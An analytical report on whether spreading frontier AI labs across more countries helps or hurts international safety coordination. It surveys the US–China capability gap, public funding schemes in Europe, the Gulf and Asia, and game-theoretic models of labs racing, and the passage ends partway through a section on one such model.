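# Does spreading frontier AI labs across more countries help or hurt safety coordination?

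## What it means to spread frontier labs, and where they are now

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the time. The leading ones are American companies. Chinese developers are some months behind, and governments in Europe, the Gulf and Asia are paying for labs of their own. Dispersal is the spread of frontier labs across more jurisdictions. A jurisdiction is a state, or a body such as the European Union, whose law binds the labs on its territory. People disagree about whether dispersal would help or hurt safety coordination. Safety coordination is joint action by labs or governments to lower AI risk by sharing warnings, setting common standards, checking that promises are kept and slowing down together.

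On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a joint research lab with the European Commission, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). In the same week, leading American companies were proposing limits on the pace of development. Anyone negotiating such limits may soon have to persuade one more lab and several more governments.

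The number of labs and the number of governments that host them can change separately, as China best shows. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) names three companies that compete at the frontier in the United States (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and more than a dozen Chinese firms with their own model families, including the food-delivery company Meituan. All of those Chinese firms answer to one government. Another start-up in Hangzhou would increase only the number of labs, while a lab in Paris would also increase the number of governments.

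### Three forms of dispersal

It is easy to argue past one another about dispersal, because the word covers three different events:

- Addition. Somebody founds a lab with money, researchers and chips that would otherwise have gone to something other than frontier AI. Total effort at the frontier rises.
- Division. The same researchers, money and chips end up in more labs than before. Total effort stays about the same, each lab has less of it, and the leader may well slow down.
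- Relocation. An existing lab moves, or opens a major site in another country. The number of labs stays the same, but another government gains some hold over one of them.

Real cases mix addition and division. The European lab will pool public computing capacity with private investment. Using public machines that would otherwise have run climate models would be addition, while hiring staff from London and San Francisco and buying chips that an American company would have bought would be division. Addition should speed up the field and division might slow it, so we can't tell which way the lab will affect the field's speed just from knowing that Europe is building it.

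A lab's location also needs careful definition. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. It trains its models on Google's chips, in Google's data centres in the United States and elsewhere. EU law applies to those models once Google offers them in Europe, wherever it trained them. So the British government can send inspectors to an office, the American government can give orders to the parent company, and the EU can keep a product off its market. Only the American government could readily halt a training run in an American data centre.

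Unlike Google, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Governments can also influence labs they do not host. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to a paper on the barriers to AI cooperation from Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs. The code is non-binding, though, and Chatham House considers it vulnerable to political pressure.

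### The map at the end of 2026

The best single yardstick for who is near the frontier is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. It treats each benchmark like an exam question. If a model has capability C, and a benchmark has difficulty D and slope a, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

D is the capability at which a model scores 50 percent, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI fits all these values together to the observed results, on a scale that puts GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to a little under a month of progress.

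According to an Epoch AI comparison with data through December 2025, every frontier model on this index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The claim about the United States holds only if Google DeepMind counts as American, because its Gemini 3 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at the end of that period, and Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom.

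The Chinese lag has varied since then. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). It beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had undercut estimates of a six-to-12-month lag. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the commentator scaling01, gave Kimi K3 a preliminary index score of about 155.5, which is 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. American labs have released stronger models since, and by late November *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. The forecasting group Sentinel gives a 73 percent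 chance that a Chinese model will score 160 by March 2027, nine months after Anthropic's Fable 5 had that score in June 2026.

Other sources say the gap has nearly closed. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3 percent for October. These figures conflict less than they seem to with the lags measured in months. Seven months of progress on Epoch's index is about eight points, or only 5 percent of a score near 150. Percentages on such scales also mean little because the zero point is arbitrary.

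For coordination, scaling01's distinction between two lags is more useful. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had the present ability of a follower, meaning a lab or country that is behind the leader but still advancing. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. This is roughly how long the leader could pause before a rival caught up, and it can be much longer than the backward-looking lag. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models will not reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, until March 2027, 11 months later. This forecast assumes that followers would keep up their pace without new American models to learn from.

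Lags also differ by skill, so a model that matches the leaders at designing web pages can still be well behind them at breaking into computers. The dangerous skills matter most here. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. When asked to exploit 41 known flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average.

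Chips are more concentrated than capabilities. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate implies that all of China had around two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a standard unit). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million. The Chinese totals may be too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because they cover only systems that researchers could verify.

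That leaves about 18 percent of computing power for everyone else, more than China has. Very little of it trains frontier models. In a chart of Epoch's model database that Dror Poleg updated in August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute. American firms probably own much of the hardware abroad too, since Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025.

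The best-known developers outside the United States and China are Mistral in Paris, Cohere in Toronto, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, LG AI Research in Seoul and Sakana AI in Tokyo. These countries produce few notable models. A chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, shows 104 notable language models from the United States in 2025, 62 from China, nine from South Korea, six from Europe and two from Britain. Mistral has the strongest claim to be near the frontier. Its Medium 3 scored about 135 on Epoch's index in May 2025, with a wide margin of error, when the frontier stood at 147. An American model had passed 135 in September 2024, so Mistral was then about eight months behind, no further than some Chinese labs have been. But that score is 19 months old, and the gap has probably not shrunk, because there is so little training compute outside the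 United States and China. Leaving aside Google DeepMind, no lab outside those two countries is near the frontier today, and spreading frontier labs beyond them is still mostly a plan.

Leads at the frontier are short. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 stayed first for about a year after March 2023, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. Chinese models have trailed the frontier by an average of seven months, so an American lab's closest competitors are mostly other American labs, under the same government.

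### What coordination asks of the parties

The four tasks of safety coordination differ a great deal in what they demand, and dispersal could easily help with one and hurt another.

Sharing warnings is the least demanding form of coordination. Somebody has to know something, have a channel to pass it on, and trust the recipient not to exploit it. Chatham House points out that developers have commercial reasons to hide what their systems can do and security reasons to hide their systems' flaws. Still, a few willing parties are enough. The British and American safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) published their findings on Kimi K3 a week after its announcement and four days before its weights were due for release. The lab that built it is in neither country.

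Common standards require agreement on what counts as dangerous and how to measure it, and governments that can make their labs comply. Countries can join one at a time, and a standard that covers most labs is worth having even if some stay out.

Verification, which means checking that a party does what it promised, is far more intrusive because inspectors may need access to data centres, training records or the models themselves. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, and the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty. Inspection also needs funding, and Britain gave its institute £100 million over two years, less than the major labs spend in a week.

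Slowing down together is the hardest form of safety coordination. Pacing means deliberately developing AI more slowly than is possible, alone or by agreement. An agreement to pace needs standards, verification and the participation of every lab that could otherwise overtake those holding back. It also needs a long enough response window, which is the time the other parties have to act after one secretly breaks the agreement and before the breach becomes decisive.

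Three terms from economics and game theory describe why this is difficult. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who causes it. The hazard externality is the part of the catastrophe risk from a lab's speed that falls on others, so the lab ignores it. A collective-action problem is a situation in which everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each does better by leaving the effort to the rest.

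A lab races when it develops AI faster, or with less safety work, than it would choose if its rivals could be bound to do the same. In a toy example, two labs each get 3 points if both pace and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each lab gets one point more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3. The numbers are invented, and real labs may see the stakes quite differently, particularly if they think mutual racing could end in disaster for themselves.

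### The two positions

People who favour dispersal argue that the present arrangement has produced little coordination. The United States hosts the leading labs and has no incentive to accept international limits, since it can regulate at home whenever it likes, and at present it mostly prefers not to. Countries without labs can do little about this. Middle powers (countries other than the United States and China with enough money, talent or market size to affect AI development) worry about losing access to foreign models, and Chatham House finds that this worry has made them less willing to adopt strict rules. European regulators also hear that they have no stake in the industry. A country with its own lab has engineers who can tell whether a safety claim is true, something to offer in a negotiation, and less to fear from losing access to foreign models. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*,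 part of a scenario project, argues that foreign governments and companies will hesitate to restrict a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's computing power. A separate Chatham House paper, on the AI market, predicts that a more multipolar industry would be harder for one or two actors to dominate. On this view, several competent governments could watch one another, and the world would be less exposed than it is now to the mistakes of one or two.

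Opponents argue that spreading labs makes a joint slowdown harder to agree on. A slowdown needs the consent of everyone who could overtake, and each new host government can refuse or hold out for better terms. According to Chatham House, rivalry between just two powers has already stalled talks on global AI governance. A host country also gets the income and prestige from its lab's speed while bearing only part of the danger, so it has reason to protect that lab. Chatham House reports that France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, pressed for softer rules on foundation models in the EU's AI Act and got them. More labs close behind the leader would leave it less room to pause and shorten the response window, and chips in more countries would be harder to track. Concentration has dangers, but it means that one legislature could slow most of the frontier with a single law, and that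 a leader with a comfortable margin can give up some of it to work on safety.

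## How public money is building labs in Europe, the Gulf and Asia

Most plans for frontier labs outside the United States and China depend on public money. Governments usually call these plans sovereign AI, meaning AI models or computing capacity under their own control. Public funding matters for safety coordination because a government can set conditions before the lab has built anything, such as outside testing, strong security or a promise to join a slowdown. The form of funding affects how much the government can demand and for how long.

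### What each way of paying gives the funder

The simplest tool is a grant, which the lab never repays. A funder has the most influence before it hands over the money, so many agencies pay in stages. Germany's innovation agency SPRIND is paying this way in a competition to found new European AI labs. According to the OECD, SPRIND has €125 million for up to ten teams over 24 months, with a maximum of €27 million per team. Ten full awards would cost €270 million, so most teams will drop out or get far less than the maximum. SPRIND hopes that up to three winners can then raise €1 billion each. SPRIND's *TEN TEAMS SELECTED FOR NEXT FRONTIER AI* (2026) lists finalists from Germany, Britain, France, Switzerland and Italy. An agency that pays in stages could easily make the next payment depend on a safety test, but it loses that influence once the winners rely on private capital.

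Donated computing time works differently because the government keeps the machine. It can see who is training models there, limit their hours and cut off a user who breaks the terms. But its control ends when the developer copies the finished model to other computers, so any safety test has to come before then.

In a guaranteed purchase, a government promises to buy a set amount of a company's product. The company can borrow against the promise, and the government can specify what it will accept, such as models that have passed a particular test. A big customer can raise a supplier's standards this way, but it usually has no say over what the supplier sells to others.

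State equity means the government buys shares in a lab. These can carry votes, a board seat, access to internal figures and sometimes a veto over a sale, and the rights last as long as the state keeps the shares. Equity is probably the best tool for influencing how fast a lab develops AI, but it also gives the government a financial interest in the lab's growth, and so a reason to shield the lab from strict rules.

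A sovereign wealth fund is a state investment fund, often built on oil revenue. It can own a lab outright and finance it for years without asking a parliament for money. It can make any demands of a lab it owns, but it makes them in private, so other governments have little way of knowing whether it has asked for any safety work. It can also buy small stakes in foreign labs, which bring profit and contacts but little control.

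### The European Future AI Initiative

Seven European states launched a joint lab, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), in December 2026. In the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the founders describe it as a non-profit research lab for projects that are too long-term for venture capital and need too much computing power for universities.

Reports differ on the lab's name, partly because it changed during planning. France, Germany and the Commission announced a "European Frontier AI initiative" in November 2025. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, reported that by January it had the backing of 30 leading researchers and a launch date in late March. The lab launched eight months late, with "Future" replacing "Frontier" in its name. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* calls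 it the European Future AI Lab and says operations are expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

The founders of Europe's flagship sovereign lab promise more than €1 billion to start it. Most of this appears to be the €800 million that private partners have pledged over five years, or €160 million a year. The partners include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, and the American chipmaker AMD, so even this sovereign lab has an American supplier among its founding funders.

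The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 AI chips running day and night. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI has roughly 150 times as many chips. If running one chip for an hour costs €2, the public computing time is worth €200 million a year, somewhat more than the private cash.

A rough calculation shows what this could train. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40 percent of that. A full year's allocation would then supply

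100 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 operations per second ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, and that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. EFAI could therefore train a model with seven times the compute of GPT-4, but only if it used a whole year's computing hours on a single run, leaving none for experiments. Newer chips would multiply that compute, but they would not close the gap with the American labs, which are buying the same chips.

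The gap should also widen. *Frontier AI initiative*, which the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wrote before the launch, cites an Epoch AI estimate that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. CFG also says the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold each year. If a model costs €1 billion in 2027 and that trend holds, its successor will cost €3.5 billion in 2028 and more than €12 billion in 2029, while EFAI has about €1 billion in cash for the whole five years.

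EFAI makes the most sense as a bet on a different kind of AI. Its founders title their research plans "Beyond Large Language Models". MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists the early priorities as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), agentic AI (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), physical AI (for robots and similar machines) and world models (which predict how an environment will change). American and Chinese labs work on all of these too. If the bet fails, EFAI may still be a good research institute, but it won't be a frontier lab. If it succeeds, the founders want start-ups to take the results to market, which could turn one public lab into several private ones in several countries.

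It is still unclear what safety conditions, if any, come with EFAI's money. CFG had recommended that the founders build the lab's mission around interpretability (understanding how a model produces its output), robustness and human agency, and that they protect sensitive research from espionage. It also hoped that a non-profit would feel less pressure to release early. The founders have so far put more stress on open science and on keeping talent in Europe. Open science is a good rule for most research, but a method that makes models much more dangerous can't be withdrawn once it is published. EFAI already has some people who could raise this problem, including Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS. He sits on EFAI's advisory committee, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

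Conditions matter more for EFAI than for a company because the EU's AI Act largely exempts research. The Act doesn't cover models built solely for scientific research, and most of its duties on other models begin when the developer puts them on the market. A non-profit lab could do a good deal of risky work before those duties applied. The founding states could use the lab's statutes to close this gap, and their best chance to do so is probably now, before it opens.

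### Free computing time for one winner

A separate European Commission programme attaches conditions to donated computing time. Under the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge gets a year's use of up to 2.5 percent of the capacity of EuroHPC, the network of supercomputers that the EU and participating states buy together. In return, the winner must train a model with a capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and make it openly available.

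The entry rules required entrants to be EU companies under EU control with a record of training models of more than 100 billion parameters, according to Cineca, the Italian supercomputing consortium. Academic partners could join, but a private company had to lead. On 19 June 2026 the European Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build a model in all 24 official EU languages. In *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the Commission's tech chief, Henna Virkkunen, promised a frontier model that would "match the best".

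That is unlikely on this much computing time. The network's largest machine, Jupiter in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. If the whole network has the equivalent of 40,000 such chips, 2.5 percent is 1,000 chips, or 8.8 million GPU hours over the year. Meta reported using 30.8 million H100 hours to train its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in 2024. EUROPA can use fewer hours because the Commission allows a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model is used for each word. Even so, it will probably produce a useful multilingual model about two years behind the frontier, which will benefit companies and public offices more than AI research.

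Applicants also had to commit to open science and compliance with the AI Act, according to DIGITAL SME's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. This is the closest thing to a safety condition in the European lab programmes, though it adds little to what the law already requires. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. On the same assumptions as before, EUROPA's hours would supply about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, so its model would be only just above the threshold for these rules. The commitment to openness has more effect, because EUROPA owes the Commission an open model and would be in an awkward position if tests showed that the model was too dangerous to release. A funder could avoid this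 by making publication depend on the test results.

### The gigafactories

The EU's largest AI spending goes to buildings and chips, including those for AI gigafactories, which are data centres big enough to develop and run very large models. The European Commission wants private companies to lead these projects, with access for start-ups, researchers, industry and the public sector. It hopes steady demand from the sites will eventually support European chip designers.

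Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported the opening of bids on 30 July. Headlines gave very different sums for the programme, but the figures are consistent. According to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*, the EU is offering up to €500 million for each of four sites and up to €1 billion for each of three larger ones, or €5 billion in all. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) limits the EU's share to 17 percent of the capital cost of a site's computing infrastructure and requires member states to at least match it. Public money would then come to €10 billion, and the total cost to €5 billion divided by 0.17, or about €29 billion. Each smaller site would cost around €2.9 billion and each larger one around €5.9 billion.

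Much of this money is still only planned. Only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026). The regulation also caps the EU's ordinary contribution to EuroHPC at €4.1 billion, which must cover supercomputers and quantum computers as well, so seven fully funded sites would need extra money from EU programmes. Private consortia must find the remaining two-thirds of the capital and pay all the running costs, which they will do only if they expect enough customers.

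The EU can either buy up to 17 percent of the computing infrastructure and own that part for at least five years, or guarantee to buy access time of the same value. Either way, it gets access time in proportion to what it pays. If the EU and a member state each pay 17 percent, public bodies control about a third of the access time and the consortium controls the rest.

This arrangement limits what the gigafactories can do for a new lab. The Council expects the next generation of frontier models to need at least three to four times as many processors as the most powerful AI factory (the EU's name for its existing public AI supercomputing centres) has now. Based on Jupiter, that is roughly 72,000 to 96,000 chips. The EU's 17 percent would be 12,000 to 16,000 chips, shared among many users. Projects that build open frontier models, chosen by EuroHPC through a competition, may get some of the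 EU's computing time free. But any lab that wants to train at the frontier will have to rent most of a site from its private owners, at a price that American labs may also be willing to pay.

Each site will have a public governance body with representatives of the Commission and the states that funded it. The consortium must get this body's approval before it signs access agreements with non-EU organisations that raise security or autonomy concerns, before control of the site passes to new owners, and before it significantly changes the site's purpose. Companies from outside the EU can join a consortium only if they meet conditions that protect the EU's security interests.

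All these conditions protect European control. Article 12b of the regulation, which governs the gigafactories, does not require tests of the models that customers train there. It does require every hosting agreement to give the EU effective scrutiny and control of the site to protect its security, and the selection criteria include security and trustworthiness of service. A cautious Commission could use these clauses to ask customers for safety tests, or even to enforce a slowdown that the EU had joined. No government has similar contractual power over the data centres that American labs build for themselves. To make this power reliable, the Commission should write the tests into the hosting agreements, which it has not yet signed.

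### Public shares and Mistral

A company also needs billions for salaries, experiments and years of losses, which chips and grants will not provide. The Commission is therefore working on a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which could invest in companies and projects in AI, semiconductors and space connectivity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. The planned size is €50 billion. Gupta (2026), in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, doubts that the fund will reach it because much of the money would have to come from private investors, a concern that also applies to the gigafactories. Gupta argues that the EU tends to hit its targets when it buys an asset or guarantees a market, but to miss them when it relies on private money it cannot control.

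Mistral is the obvious candidate for such a fund. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. The Dutch company ASML, whose machines every maker of advanced chips needs, supplied €1.3 billion of this and became the largest shareholder outside the founding team, with about 11 percent. The French state holds a small stake through its investment bank, Bpifrance, which also took part in the round, as did Nvidia and several American venture capital firms. At the Paris summit in December 2026, Mistral agreed with ASML to develop European computing capacity for advanced models, and with BMW and Siemens to build models for vehicle design and safety simulation.

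Mistral's known safety obligations come mainly from law and from its own promises. It has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. In 2024 it also joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge by companies at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and to stop developing a model if they cannot keep its risks below a set limit. A large public investment would let the EU turn such promises into shareholder rights. The fund's rules have not been written yet, so the Commission can still include these rights.

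### The Gulf

Gulf governments can move faster than the EU because they own most of what they fund. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, builds data centres and AI systems. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. Its investors include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and Microsoft, which put in $1.5 billion in 2024. The emirate also finances the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and the Technology Innovation Institute, the research arm of a government council. Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, which the kingdom's Public Investment Fund set up in 2025.

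The models from these institutions have mostly fallen further behind the frontier. The Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon 180B was among the largest open-weight models when it came out in September 2023, but the institute has since concentrated on much smaller ones. G42 and MBZUAI helped build Jais, an Arabic and English model. MBZUAI based its September 2025 reasoning model, K2 Think, on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, although the university has also trained open models from scratch. Humain's main model, ALLaM, specialises in Arabic.

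The Gulf has put far larger sums into other countries' labs. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun also chairs, has bought stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. In February 2026 Humain announced a $3 billion investment in xAI, about three times EFAI's launch funding. Both countries are also building large data centres, as far as American chip export licences allow. This is mostly relocation, since American labs gain sites and shareholders in the Gulf but no new frontier lab is created there.

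The best-known safety conditions in the Gulf came with Microsoft's investment in G42. The deal included a binding agreement on secure and responsible AI development, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments, and gave Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, a seat on G42's board. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute also signed the Seoul commitments, and G42 has published a safety framework. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the two organizations' state owners would enforce these promises against their own interests. But the Microsoft deal shows that a foreign investor can demand conditions, and that a state-backed company will accept them when it badly needs the technology.

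### South Korea, Japan and India

South Korea runs the most openly competitive programme. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build sovereign foundation models (large general-purpose models) and offered about 530 billion won ($390 million) of support in chips, data and staff. The ministry wanted the models to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. It planned to judge the teams about every six months and keep only two by 2027.

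LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage survived the first cut in January 2026, with models of roughly 100 billion to 520 billion parameters. The ministry dropped NC AI because of its scores, and Naver Cloud because its model reused a component from Alibaba, which broke the rule that teams must build their models independently. The ministry later added a start-up, Motif Technologies. The Naver decision shows that a funder can strictly enforce a condition it cares about, and the ministry could eliminate a team for failing a safety test in the same way. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, imposes special safety duties only from 10^26 training operations, and these models are probably far below that.

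Since 2024, the Japanese economy ministry's GENIAC programme has subsidised computing power for dozens of AI projects chosen through open calls, including a 100-billion-parameter model by the Tokyo company Preferred Networks. In December 2025, the Japanese press reported a much bigger plan to provide about ¥1 trillion ($6.4 billion) over five years to a new company backed by SoftBank and Preferred Networks. The company would build a trillion-parameter model and adapt it for robots. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on voluntary cooperation and carries no penalties, so the terms of this support could be the government's strongest means of influencing the company.

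India has spread its money widely. The government approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with ₹103.7 billion (about $1.25 billion) over five years, much of it for chips that start-ups and researchers can rent cheaply. From about 500 proposals for Indian foundation models, it chose a dozen developers in several rounds. The first was Sarvam AI, which got 4,096 H100 chips for six months, or about 18 million GPU hours. In February 2026 Sarvam presented a 105-billion-parameter model focused on Indian languages. The mission also pays for safety research on subjects such as bias and deepfake detection. This research is worthwhile, but funding it does not require Sarvam to pass a test before releasing a model.

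### Which programmes could reach the frontier

Comparisons of these budgets can only be rough. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) found that the EU has no consistent method for tagging AI spending, and governments often count private pledges and earlier funding in their totals. But the leading labs spend so much more that these errors hardly matter. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that OpenAI expected to take in about $13 billion that year and spend $9 billion more than that, or about $22 billion in total. Japan's plan averages about $1.3 billion a year and India's about $250 million. EFAI's cash comes to €200 million a year, about what OpenAI was spending every four days.

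Funding isn't the only thing that matters, since Chinese labs stay fairly close to the frontier with much less computing power than American ones. But China has far more AI researchers than any middle power, and its labs learn a great deal from American models. A small programme can also learn from those models, which can help it keep up with the leading labs but is unlikely to put it ahead of them.

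None of these programmes is likely to produce a frontier lab by itself on its present budget. Japan's new company and the winners in South Korea could become solid followers, since both countries combine public money with large industrial groups. India's mission and the Grand Challenge will mainly produce users and models for local languages. The Gulf has enough money for a frontier lab but has mostly chosen to buy stakes in American ones. Europe's best chance is probably Mistral, or a start-up that grows out of EFAI or SPRIND's competition. Either would need to rent most of a gigafactory and raise billions from the equity fund, and neither the gigafactory nor the fund exists yet.

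The Commission expects to name the winning gigafactory bids in early 2027, and the sites should open within 18 months of signing their contracts. A European lab could therefore not start a frontier training run at one before the second half of 2028. Any slowdown agreement that governments negotiate before then would need the same host governments as one negotiated today, chiefly the United States and China.

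## How the number of competing labs changes speed and safety

If one of these programmes eventually produces a frontier lab, the labs already at the frontier may respond by developing faster or taking less care. Nobody can test this in advance, so researchers have modelled it. In most of these models, more labs mean more danger, but some reasonable changes to the assumptions weaken or reverse the result. The models below include only labs, not the governments that host them.

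### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, model a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk.

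A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 5, the skill gap between the best and worst possible teams gives the best team a lead five times as large as what any team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

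The effect of extra teams depends on what the teams know. If no team knows even its own capability, all of them choose the same safety level in equilibrium, and the probability of disaster is

1 − µ/(en)

as long as µ is less than en, and zero otherwise. With µ = 1 and e = 1, that comes to 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five. Extra teams do no harm only while en stays at or below µ, where every team takes full precautions. Enmity and the number of teams appear only as a product, so doubling one is exactly as bad as doubling the other.

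If every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up, ∆. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety level to s − ∆, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore gives up once s is no higher than ∆/e, so the leader sets s to ∆/e, or to 1 if ∆/e is more than 1. Extra teams raise the danger because they make a close runner-up more likely, but a team that is sure to finish third or lower has no effect.

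The exception is when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In that case, only weak teams take big risks. Extra teams still raise the danger if µ is small, but they lower it if µ is large, because the winner of a bigger field is more likely to be a strong team that can be careful and still win. With e = 0.5, the formulas imply that five teams are more dangerous than two when µ is below about 3.8 and less dangerous when it is above. At that threshold the risk of disaster is only about 5 percent, so extra teams help mainly when the race is already fairly safe.

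Real labs know a fair amount about one another from benchmarks and using each other's products, so the public case is probably the closest to reality. The whole model depends on the assumption that one team wins outright and only that team's precautions matter.

### The same resources in more labs

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or beat people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while investing in safety delays AGI but lowers the chance that it ends in catastrophe.

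The economists then divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms. In their model, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so the industry as a whole moves faster and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. This result depends on firms wanting to be first and on their speeds adding up. In reality the speeds may not add up, because a frontier training run needs a great many chips working together. Ten labs with a tenth of the chips each may advance the frontier more slowly than one lab with all of them.

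In the model, the expected payoff of reaching AGI, for the firm that does it, also turns from positive to negative once the number of firms passes a critical level. Firms race even when the payoff is negative. In an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

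In an example with invented numbers, a working AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, and any AGI has a 15 percent chance of causing one. Building AGI is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A firm without rivals would stop and get 0. But if a rival is going to build AGI anyway, staying out is worth −15, which is worse than −6.5, so the firm does better by racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result by a different method, and calls the conditions that produce it the "suicide region".

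The critical size also affects whether public funding improves safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market below the critical size, it also makes AGI safer because firms spend part of the money on safety. In a more crowded market, it makes AGI more dangerous. A subsidy that would help with two or three labs could therefore do harm with ten. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think consolidation could help in some circumstances, as could a public lab that enters the race and develops cautiously.

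### What one more month is worth to a lab

In the two models above, labs trade safety against speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, holds safety effort fixed and studies only how fast labs go. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N labs chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research and keeps that share throughout the period. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

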